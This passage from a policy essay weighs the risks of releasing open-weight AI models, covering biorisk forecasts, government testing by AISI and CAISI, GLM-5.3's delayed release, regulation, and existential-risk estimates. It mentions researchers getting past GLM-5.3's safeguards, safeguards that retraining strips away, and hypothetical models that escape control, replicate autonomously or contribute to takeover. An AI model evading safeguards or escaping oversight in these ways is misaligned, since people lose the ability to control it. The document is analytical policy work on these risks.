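| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, within months of the forecasts and at least five years before most of these experts expected it.

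Although the condition has come true, it is probably a mistake to conclude that the risk is now 1.5%. People who expect an event in the 2030s are likely to imagine much else changing along with it, so if it arrives early without those changes, it is weaker evidence of higher risk. The survey by Parry and colleagues supports this reading. It took place after the o3 result was public, and its median was still 0.3%, even though its definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two groups of participants were different, so the comparison is only rough.

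In that later survey, the forecasters instead overestimated how many novices with AI would complete the core laboratory tasks. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, compared with 16% for the generalists. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

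People underestimated how soon AI would pass a difficult test and overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. Anyone forecasting a danger threshold has to predict both. The forecasters now expect AI's help to beginners to change little, with 7% of AI-assisted novices succeeding in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Those figures should have wide margins of error, given how badly similar forecasters misjudged the pace of the test scores.

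Some forecasts may never be settled. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* gives late 2025 as the median date by which AI could help novices acquire and use biological weapons. The Massachusetts trial covered too little of that process to show whether the date was right.

The institute's question about precautions is the most relevant to open release. In the scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with two precautions in place. One was a requirement that the strongest models stay closed, combined with protection against jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals). The other was a law requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders.

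This suggests that experts think precautions could remove most of the added risk, but it doesn't show how much of that reduction would come from keeping weights closed. The institute asked about closed weights and jailbreak protection together, and the 0.4% also assumes screening. If screening accounts for nearly all of the reduction, publishing a dangerous model would add much less risk than the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% implies. A survey could separate the two effects by comparing experts' estimates for open and closed models, with screening in both cases. The existing estimates also concern a hypothetical law and come from people whose forecasts about AI had already proved unreliable.

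### Waiting for evidence or acting on doubt

One response to this uncertainty is to let open releases continue until there is good evidence of harm. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Reuel, Casper and colleagues (2024) judged existing studies of AI and biological risk to be at an early stage and often speculative. They argued that assessing the risk with confidence requires a sound account of how AI would increase it and a robust way to test that account. Several of them worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish open models, but the criticism was fair at the time. The large laboratory trial came later and found less uplift than most people had expected.

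Lambert adds that people feared open models after GPT-2 in 2019 and again after GPT-4 in 2023, and that both waves of fear passed. He concludes that fears should stay specific, because a country that banned open models in general would lose its influence over them while others kept building them. This history is a reason to doubt anyone who claims certainty, but it is weaker evidence that the next model is safe, because each alarm concerned a more capable model than the last, and several false alarms might well come before a real threshold. Lambert also grants that open image models crossed a line with sexual deepfakes, and that hacking might make some future releases "morally grey".

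The opposite response is to withhold a model if its developer cannot rule out that it is dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar, tiered approach, in which a model would be only as open as rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety justify. This puts the burden of proof on the developer.

| Decision | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish until there is evidence of harm | People get the benefits at once | People may die, and nobody can recall the copies |
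| Hold back until danger is ruled out | Hospitals, companies and researchers go without | The harm is prevented, or delayed until someone else publishes a similar model |

Whether it is better to publish or withhold a model depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be. If publishing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much damage as withholding a safe one, withholding is better whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. If the damage is only twice as great, the chance has to exceed 1 in 3. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" danger could mean either probability, so it ought to say roughly what probability it has in mind.

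If a release raised the annual risk of a major epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%, the figures in the institute's survey, it would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and far more if the epidemic resembled Covid-19. Sceptics would reject the 1.5%, and nobody has shown that any one open release would have such an effect. But to dismiss the risk, they would need to be confident that the true increase is much smaller, since even a tenth of the survey's increase would mean 120 expected deaths a year from a single decision to release a model.

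Waiting for evidence makes the most sense when people can learn from it, and they learn very little about rare disasters this way. If the annual risk of a disastrous epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still 86%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore barely help anyone decide which estimate is right. Attacks on small companies are much more frequent, their victims can usually recover, and software makers can fix the flaws, so waiting is easier to defend there, but it would be a poor policy for attacks on power grids.

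A developer that withholds a model because it might be dangerous may never resolve that doubt. Once models score near the maximum on the cheap tests, the developer might be unable to prove that even a fairly weak model is safe, and a temporary delay could become a permanent ban on useful models. A withheld model can still be published later, whereas a published one can't be recalled, but researchers can't recover the time they spend without access. A developer can limit this loss by stating in advance what result would let it publish, such as a trial large enough to show that the share of novices who succeed at a dangerous task with the model's help is below a stated limit.

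Developers can also publish a modified model. Constantin reports that Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing hacking material from its training data. If the danger was hacking ability at the level of Mythos 5, that precaution was not enough. Moonshot had published the weights about a month before AISI's results came out.

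## How governments and developers monitor open models and act on the results

AISI's results for Kimi K3.1 Pro came too late to influence whether Moonshot published the weights. NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that had defined the marginal risk of open models, expected this problem in 2024 and proposed a monitoring program in response.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considers three policies. The government could restrict open weights, monitor them while building up its ability to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring and kept open the option of restricting some kinds of weights later. As NTIA (2024) describes it in a fact sheet, the program has three stages:

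1. Collect evidence. The government studies the safety of powerful models and what people do with them, supports outside research, and maintains indicators for specific risks. One indicator might be how far the best open model gets through a simulated network.
2. Evaluate the evidence. The government sets thresholds for its indicators that signal a possible change of policy. It keeps revising its benchmarks, and it employs people with technical, legal and social-science expertise.
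3. Act on it. The government could restrict access to models. It could also restrict materials needed for biological weapons, work with other countries on norms, or invest in research.

The thresholds are probably the most important part, though NTIA proposed no numbers for them. Without thresholds, a government can collect worrying results for years and never have to decide whether to act.

### What AISI and CAISI do

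Britain's AISI and its American counterpart CAISI together come closest to carrying out NTIA's plan, although NTIA was advising the US government and AISI had no duty to follow it. AISI has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. CAISI grew out of a testing program that began under the Biden administration. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says major developers have voluntarily agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, mainly for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Neither institute can stop a company from publishing weights.

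| What NTIA proposed | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Research on powerful models and their uses | Regular tests of leading open models, but little on how people use them |
| Support for outside research | AISI has set out open problems and helps write papers on them |
| Indicators for specific risks | Good ones for hacking, weaker ones for biology |
| Thresholds for changing policy | A classified American one for hacking, and no public one for open models |
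| Revised benchmarks | AISI built harder simulated networks as models began to solve the old ones |
| Restrictions or other action | Warnings to defenders and voluntary early access for the US government |

For hacking, the first stage is in fairly good shape, but the second is much weaker. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for a classified process to measure models' hacking abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. It makes sense to keep the tests secret, since developers could otherwise train for them. But outsiders can't hold a government to a threshold they haven't seen, and an open developer can't tell how close its next model is to it.

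### Most results arrive after the weights

| Model | Weights public (2026) | Government results | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | CAISI, July 8 | 22 days after |
| Kimi K3 | July 27 | AISI and CAISI, July 23 | 4 days before |
| GLM-5.3 | About August 28 | CAISI, September 17 | About three weeks after |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | By November 5 | AISI, December 8 | At least 33 days after |

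CAISI (2026) gives the dates for GLM-5.2, and Fasano and colleagues give the date of CAISI's GLM-5.3 assessment. Japan's institute took even longer. According to 日本時事新聞, it published its evaluation of GLM-5.3 on October 30, about nine weeks after Z.ai was due to release the weights.

Kimi K3 is the exception because Moonshot let customers use the model before it published the weights. UK AISI and CAISI reported their results a week after the launch, so a government can quickly test a Chinese model's hacking skills if the developer sells access first. But K3's hosting arrangement limited which tests the institutes could run, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. They judged K3 to be well below the best closed models, and Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

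Even a thorough test of this kind would not show what the model could do after retraining, because nobody outside the company can retrain a model they reach only through its service. To learn before release how capable retraining could make the model, a government would need an early copy of the weights or would have to rely on the developer's own tests.

### Modified versions, copies and incidents

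Developers of open models rarely report tests of modified versions. Casper and colleagues, four of whom list AISI as an affiliation, point out that there is no standard way to do such tests. Results depend heavily on how the testers modify the model, so two competent laboratories could reach different conclusions about the same release. Casper and colleagues worry that developers will meanwhile add superficial safeguards that do well in ordinary tests but fail once someone retrains the model. The government tests of 2026 also used open models only as their developers had released them.

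The number of open models also makes monitoring difficult. Casper and colleagues ask how anyone could evaluate thousands of them, and say sites such as Hugging Face already struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. But the task may be manageable for the largest models. In early September 2026, Z.ai's download page for *GLM-5.3* listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Fine-tuning a model with 753 billion parameters is expensive, so few people do it and post the result. An institute could examine three fine-tuned versions individually, but not the more than 170,000 public models built on Qwen.

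The same page listed 410,074 downloads in a month. Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used, since a hosting company could serve thousands of customers from one copy. The list of modified versions also includes only those that people choose to upload, so a version of GLM-5.3 that a criminal group retrained in private would not appear.

To trace a model, researchers can build an identifying mark into its weights, or compare two sets of weights to estimate whether one descends from the other. Casper and colleagues also discuss ways for a developer to prove how it trained a model. Such methods could show which public models come from a dangerous one, and perhaps help enforce licenses. They would help much less after an attack, because investigators usually have only what the attacker left on the victim's machine, which rarely includes the model.

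Incident reports could fill part of this gap, but only if they identify the model, state whether someone had modified it and where it ran, and estimate what the attackers could have done without it. Axios reports that the security company Dream found "open-source AI agents" in an automated attack on Taiwan's government in August 2026. That description doesn't establish that an open-weight model was involved, because an open-source agent tool can run on a closed model. Casper and colleagues consider incident reporting important but leave it outside their paper, which is about technical safeguards.

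### Preparation time

Monitoring is useful even when it can't stop a release, because defenders can learn from it what is coming. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before others can get the same capability without safeguards. AISI calls the time they have to do this "preparation time".

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had described a broader version of this idea in April 2025. In the essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argued that the cost of reaching any given AI capability falls over time, so trying to prevent its spread permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls. She proposed that society instead make the most of the "adaptation buffer", the interval between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Toner's term applies to any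 dangerous capability, whereas AISI's describes a window for defenders against hacking.

A July 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reaches a similar conclusion more bluntly. It says governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as strong as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls keeping such models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". That is probably right in the long run, but a delay of even a few months is very valuable to defenders who can use the time.

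#### Can defenders use the months they have?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Z.ai was due to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits, at the end of August. Defenders therefore had four to five months to prepare. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access through Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers can still exploit those vulnerabilities until someone fixes them and users install the fixes.

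How much five months helps therefore depends on the kind of system. In an example with invented dates, a closed model reaches a certain hacking ability in month 0 and an open model reaches the same ability in month 5.

| System | Flaw found | Fix ready | Most copies updated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website run by its own maker | Month 1 | Month 1.5 | Month 1.5 | 3.5 months to spare |
| Web browser | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | 2 months to spare |
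| Hospital scanner | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 16 | 11 months late |

Doubling the preparation time to ten months would still leave the scanner exposed for six months. Shortening the year between a fix and its installation, or keeping the scanner off the internet, would help equipment like this more than slightly delaying open models.

Publishing security fixes can also help attackers. Epoch AI showed in October 2026 that an AI model can turn a published fix into a working attack before users receive the update. If defenders use their head start to publish thousands of fixes, they protect people who update quickly but also give attackers hints for targeting everyone else. The fixes are still worth publishing, since attackers with a strong model might find many of the flaws anyway. But an organization that updates slowly may be most at risk in the days or months after a fix appears, regardless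 of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI disagree about who benefits from open models. Delangue says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. Papadatos considers this overstated, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Both can be right, since Delangue is describing a company with skilled engineers and Papadatos is describing a typical victim. This suggests that open models will widen the gap between well-defended and poorly defended organizations.

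Preparation time gives little direct help to someone who can't use the closed model. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos 5. Under that order, a bank in Brazil would have had to rely on fixes from software makers with access, or wait for an open model and start preparing at the same time as the attackers.

Large models are expensive to run, so attackers with a single graphics card have to wait until a smaller model is as capable. This gives defenders a second, shorter period to prepare. A hospital that can't prepare in time for well-funded groups might still be ready for attackers with less money.

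### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai gave the clearest public example of test results affecting an open release. On August 14, 2026, the company launched GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time it would test and strengthen the model's safeguards and give selected security partners controlled access. Axios reports that the company presented the eventual release as a benefit to defenders, writing on X that an open world "must also have an open shield". In the same post it acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

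Z.ai treated hacking ability as a reason to delay releasing open weights, despite strong commercial reasons to publish. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organization, said this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)). Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral observer, but the precedent seems real.

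The benefit of the two-week delay is less clear. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training is part of the released weights, and Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most of their simulated attempts. The delay gave Z.ai's partners some time to look for flaws, but it was about a tenth of the time that had passed since Mythos Preview.

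Z.ai also announced the length of the delay before it had finished testing, which suggests that it expected to release the model regardless of the results. Under a firmer policy, the company would have stated which results would lead to a longer delay or a changed model. Its page for GLM-5.3 gives benchmark scores but does not mention the delay or the results of the extra testing.

That page does include the useful admission that GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than Z.ai expected as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find flaws but, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, had not intended such a large jump in its ability to exploit them. A developer's training plan is therefore a poor substitute for testing the finished model, and a rule that applies only to models designed for hacking would not cover models like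 this one.

Government tests have had less effect on release. Three of the four assessments in the table above were published after the weights had been released, and the fourth gave Moonshot little reason to wait. Companies still have almost complete control over whether and when to release weights.

### American, European and Chinese rules

The June executive order created a voluntary framework under which developers can give the US government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. Taft notes that the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. In early August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) added that the exemption was for American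 open models and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

About a week later, the White House was reportedly preparing to include open models in its testing framework once they reached frontier-level capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). As of September 10, the administration had not released the framework's text, which would settle whether open models are included (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). Even if they are, the framework is voluntary and concerns cybersecurity, so it would not require anyone to test a model for biological risk. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is mandatory and has no exemption for open weights, but it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

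The European Union's rules go further. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, excuses most open models from some of its documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Any developer that offers such a model in the EU must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the developer is based elsewhere. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start enforcing these duties in August 2026.

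It isn't obvious that the strongest Chinese models exceed 10^25 operations. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion of them for each token. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 40 billion = 2.4 × 10^11 operations per token

10^25 ÷ (2.4 × 10^11) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

A developer that trained such a model on 30 trillion tokens would stay below the limit, however good the model was at hacking, because the automatic trigger depends on how much computing went into a model rather than on what the model can do. The Commission can still designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

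The Act's remedies also work better for closed models. The Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model, but withdrawing an open model would end only official downloads and leave existing copies running. Similarly, a developer can report only the incidents it hears about, which may include few that involve private copies.

China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology, according to Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they apply more directly to a company's chatbot than to weights that foreigners download. President Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing "human control" over AI. The two-week delay of GLM-5.3 therefore looks like the company's own choice, although officials may also have spoken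 to the company privately.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026, American officials were reportedly considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open models. On July 24, more than 200 companies and other organizations responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Hugging Face, and security companies such as CrowdStrike. Anthropic did not sign, and published a reply within days.

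The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that the developer loses control of them. Its best argument is that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar strength that they can run on confidential data, adapt to their own systems and test without asking permission. Closed models had just refused to help Hugging Face investigate a breach, but GLM-5.2 did help. The letter adds that closed models can fail too, and that if the economy relies on a few of them, one theft or bad update could affect a large part of it. Many independent researchers can examine an open model and find problems its developer missed. The letter also warns that development would move abroad if the United States restricted open models too early.

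Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. It argues that banning American businesses from using open models would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but do nothing about misuse, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The strength of this proposal is that nobody has to decide beforehand whether open models are safe, because the models are tested while there is still time to act on the results.

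Anthropic disagrees most sharply with the letter about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. It thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even in the best case. The letter's argument is strongest for software, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. It doesn't carry over to vaccines, which would still have to go through clinical trials and be manufactured even if every laboratory had a better model.

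The two sides agree on more than their public dispute suggested. Both oppose banning open models as a category, accept that nobody can recall published weights, and think open models improve competition and give customers more control. They also support targeted legal and commercial measures against improper distillation, though they might disagree about which cases are improper. Anthropic also wants to stop sales of powerful chips to China, a subject the letter doesn't cover. Each position suits its supporters' business, since Nvidia sells chips, other signatories host open models, and Anthropic competes with open models and the Chinese companies that make them.

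OpenAI signed the letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, also warned on August 17, in response to the launch of GLM-5.3, that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

The remaining dispute is mostly about when the government may act. The letter favors protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is easier to defend for hacking than for biology, where the first demonstrated harm might be an epidemic. Anthropic would let a test result justify action before anyone is hurt, but its reply doesn't specify which results should stop a release.

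The choice of pass mark matters because the same test could have very different consequences for closed and open models. If a closed and an open model both gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, the closed one might pass because its developer can block those requests, while the open one would fail. Supporters of open models could reasonably see this as in effect a ban on open models, and Anthropic could reply that the difference in risk is real. The only ways to avoid this conflict are to keep dangerous skills out of open models or to accept that some models should stay closed. Anthropic thinks new training methods may make the first option possible.

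Testing also takes longer in some fields than in others. AISI and CAISI took a week to do a preliminary test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. The Massachusetts trial of novices in a laboratory took eight months from start to published results, which is longer than most estimates of the lag between open and closed models. A law requiring biological tests before release would therefore have to rely on written tests, which provide weaker evidence, or delay each model until its rivals had overtaken it.

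## What open release means for existential risk

Humanity could recover from most of the harms that governments test open models for. Covid-19 killed perhaps 30 million people, and more than 99% of the world's population survived it. A release that made another such pandemic more likely would add a great deal to catastrophic risk but very little to existential risk. Open models could affect existential risk in other ways, and some of these would reduce it.

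| What release allows | Effect on existential risk | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty misuse | Raises it | Survivors of almost any attack could probably rebuild |
| Wider access to AI that speeds up AI research | Raises it | Most people lack the computing power to exploit it |
| AI systems that run without an owner's control | Raises it | They might never gain much power |
| Safety research outside the companies | Lowers it | Much of it may not need the strongest models |
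| Public awareness of what AI can do | Lowers it | Countries may respond by racing |
| Less concentrated power | Probably lowers it | Frightened governments might take more power |

### How release could raise the risk

For misuse to threaten humanity's future, an attack would have to be far worse than Covid-19 or leave society too weak to handle some later danger. Forecasters have tended to consider this unlikely. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, experts and generalists both rated biological threats a less likely cause of catastrophe or extinction than AI or nuclear weapons, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* Those forecasts predate ChatGPT and may be a poor guide if AI helps design pathogens worse than any in nature.

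AI that can do AI research raises the risk less directly. While only a few closed developers have such a system, governments know whom to regulate, and the companies could in principle agree to slow down, but nobody can make that agreement with everyone who has downloaded a model. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected AI to take the form of algorithms that anyone could build on. He now finds open weights less frightening because people can use a strong model without being able to make a better one. This becomes less reassuring as models become able to do AI research.

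An AI system might also keep running on computers without authorization, either because someone set it loose or because it escaped. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that a 2026 bill in Congress that would require companies to be able to switch off their models could not work for open ones. A runaway model might still achieve little, because it would have to find computing power it could use without anyone noticing. An AI that a government or large company had chosen to rely on would start with far more influence.

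### How release could lower it

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects open weights to reduce the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power and people lose their influence over the future (*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, 2025). One reason is that open weights help safety research outside AI companies. It is unclear how much of this research needs the strongest models, because researchers often prefer small ones that are cheaper to run. Companies could also give researchers deep access without releasing the weights publicly. Mowshowitz thinks this can be a better trade-off, although the weights might leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did.

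Greenblatt also thinks open models make more people aware of how capable AI has become, which might lead governments to act sooner. The reaction to Kimi K3 is mixed evidence for this. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research. Mowshowitz describes reports that the commerce secretary was discussing with American laboratories how their open models could catch up. Both look more like responses to foreign competition than to the risk of losing control of AI.

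Wider access makes it harder for one company or government to monopolize advanced AI and use it to impose a permanent tyranny. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute calls preventing such concentration the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review. Alexander suspects that open weights could determine whether people enter an AI-dominated future as "free yeomen" or corporate serfs.

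Release could also concentrate power. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that authoritarian governments already use open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi for surveillance. Equal access to weights doesn't mean equal power, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. Mowshowitz argues that if open models became dangerous enough, governments would need intrusive surveillance to keep control, which would leave people less free than if nobody had published the models.

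### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths a year

Greenblatt made one of the few attempts to quantify this trade-off. In June 2025, he considered a world in which developers published models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and compared it with one in which only closed models could do this and their safeguards worked well. He estimated that publishing the models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly from rare pandemics.

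Greenblatt put the deaths from Covid-19 at about 30 million and thought the models would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". Those two figures alone don't produce his total:

0.1% × 30 million = 30,000 deaths a year

The figure would reach 100,000 if the added chance were about 0.33% a year or if the average pandemic killed 100 million people. The average could be that high even if most pandemics were no worse than Covid-19. For example, it would be 100 million if nine in ten pandemics killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 730 million. Greenblatt's explanation allows for both adjustments. He says that a few extreme pandemics account for much of the total deaths (a heavy tail), and that one widely reported attack could inspire many more.

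Other forecasters give higher probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey found a rise from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, or 1.2 percentage points. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters would double their estimate of the risk if a repeat of the Massachusetts laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift. Doubling their latest median of 0.2% would add 0.2 points. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only attackers acting alone. It estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack.

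| Source | Added chance per year | Average deaths per epidemic needed for 100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 0.1 points | 100 million |
| Parry and colleagues | 0.2 points | 50 million |
| GovAI | 0.85 points | 12 million |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 1.2 points | 8 million |

None of the last three sources is specifically about open release, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that Greenblatt's probability is modest and that his total depends mostly on severity. GovAI's report puts the added deaths at 12,000 a year, less than an eighth of Greenblatt's total, even though its increase in probability is much larger. Its estimate implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The six experts and five forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar medians but were highly uncertain.

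Even 100,000 expected deaths, Greenblatt's estimate, would be hard to see in mortality statistics. A reader of his post calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics would kill an average of 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Another 100,000 deaths would raise that average by about 4%.

Greenblatt guessed that developers might cut the risk by a factor of two or three by filtering virology out of the training data, and that much better screening of DNA orders could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. Filtering alone would leave 33,000 to 50,000 expected deaths a year.

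Greenblatt also compared the deaths with the ordinary benefits of open models. Valued at $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion. To outweigh that, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% compared with offering the same model only as a closed service. He doubted that it would. He would reject release if its only benefits were privacy for hospitals and savings for companies.

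### Why he still thinks release may be worthwhile

Greenblatt puts the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and he expects takeover and other causes connected with AI to kill about 20% of humanity on average. Compared with a risk of that size, 100,000 deaths are very few. With a world population of 8.23 billion, the break-even point is

100,000 ÷ 8.23 billion ≈ 0.0012%

Lowering the probability of human extinction by 0.0012 percentage points would therefore save as many people in expectation as the models killed in a year. If the models killed that many people every year for five years, the reduction would have to be about 0.006 points to offset the deaths. A smaller reduction would be enough for anyone who also counts the future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

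How plausible this is depends on how likely extinction seems to begin with. The next table covers a single year of deaths.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk that release must remove |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 12% |

Someone who shares Greenblatt's pessimism needs to believe only that open models make safety research very slightly more successful. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 10,000, open models would have to remove an eighth of that risk, which is far less believable.

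The break-even calculation applies equally if publishing the weights raises the risk of extinction. An increase of just 0.0012 percentage points would cause as many expected deaths as biological attacks, about 100,000. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models could help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably harmful overall. If safety research lowered the risk by 0.05 points and faster progress in capabilities raised it by 0.04, the net benefit would be 0.01 points, or about 820,000 expected lives saved. If the two figures were reversed, release would cause about 820,000 expected deaths in addition to the 100,000 from biological attacks. Nobody can measure either effect nearly that precisely.

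Greenblatt's conclusion therefore rests on a benefit he doesn't quantify. He says the case depends on "tricky quantitative questions" about safety research and public awareness, and he doesn't try to justify it fully. He does estimate the deaths, but that estimate barely affects the answer for anyone who thinks takeover is likely. He says the benefit would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models, and that it probably wouldn't justify the deaths if he trusted governments and companies to handle later risks well.

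Because of this uncertainty, Greenblatt does not campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a future risk. He would consider it aggressive for a company to publish such a model without a decision by an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. But he also thinks people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against release at this level, because doing so would be politically damaging and might not reduce the risk they care about. He would rather they press companies to honor their own safety policies and test their models honestly.

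### Capabilities that would reverse his view

Greenblatt thinks open weights will probably become harmful on balance once models can significantly accelerate AI research. He roughly sets this threshold at algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so that a year's improvement in training methods would take eight months. He thinks the same of models capable of autonomous replication and adaptation, which could keep themselves running, spread to new computers and adjust to obstacles without human help. He also includes models that significantly accelerate research on biological weapons, though he is less sure about those. He adds that a release can be harmful if it reveals important training advances that rival developers don't already know.

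#### Speeding up AI research

By late 2026, Anthropic's models had probably met his first condition. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week study with access to internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

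These figures measure overall progress, which comes from both better algorithms and more computing, whereas Greenblatt's condition concerns algorithms alone. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, if computing grows at its old rate while overall progress doubles, algorithms must have more than doubled their pace. If algorithms used to contribute half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would account for a 2.6-fold speedup in algorithmic progress. The same calculation gives about 1.6 for the 1.4 estimate, just above Greenblatt's 1.5, and less than 1.2 for the bottom of METR's range.

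In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't properly check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the review or see the unredacted version.

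There is no comparable measurement for open models, but the indirect evidence suggests they are weaker at research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test in which an AI agent has to measure a material's properties using a simulator that may be wrong. He reports that when the simulator left out real physics, only the newest closed models were reliable at their default settings, and open-weight models failed altogether. But useful automated research is no longer confined to the largest companies. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that the start-up Intology has built an automated researcher that improves open-weight models and, given very large amounts of computing, beats a human baseline.

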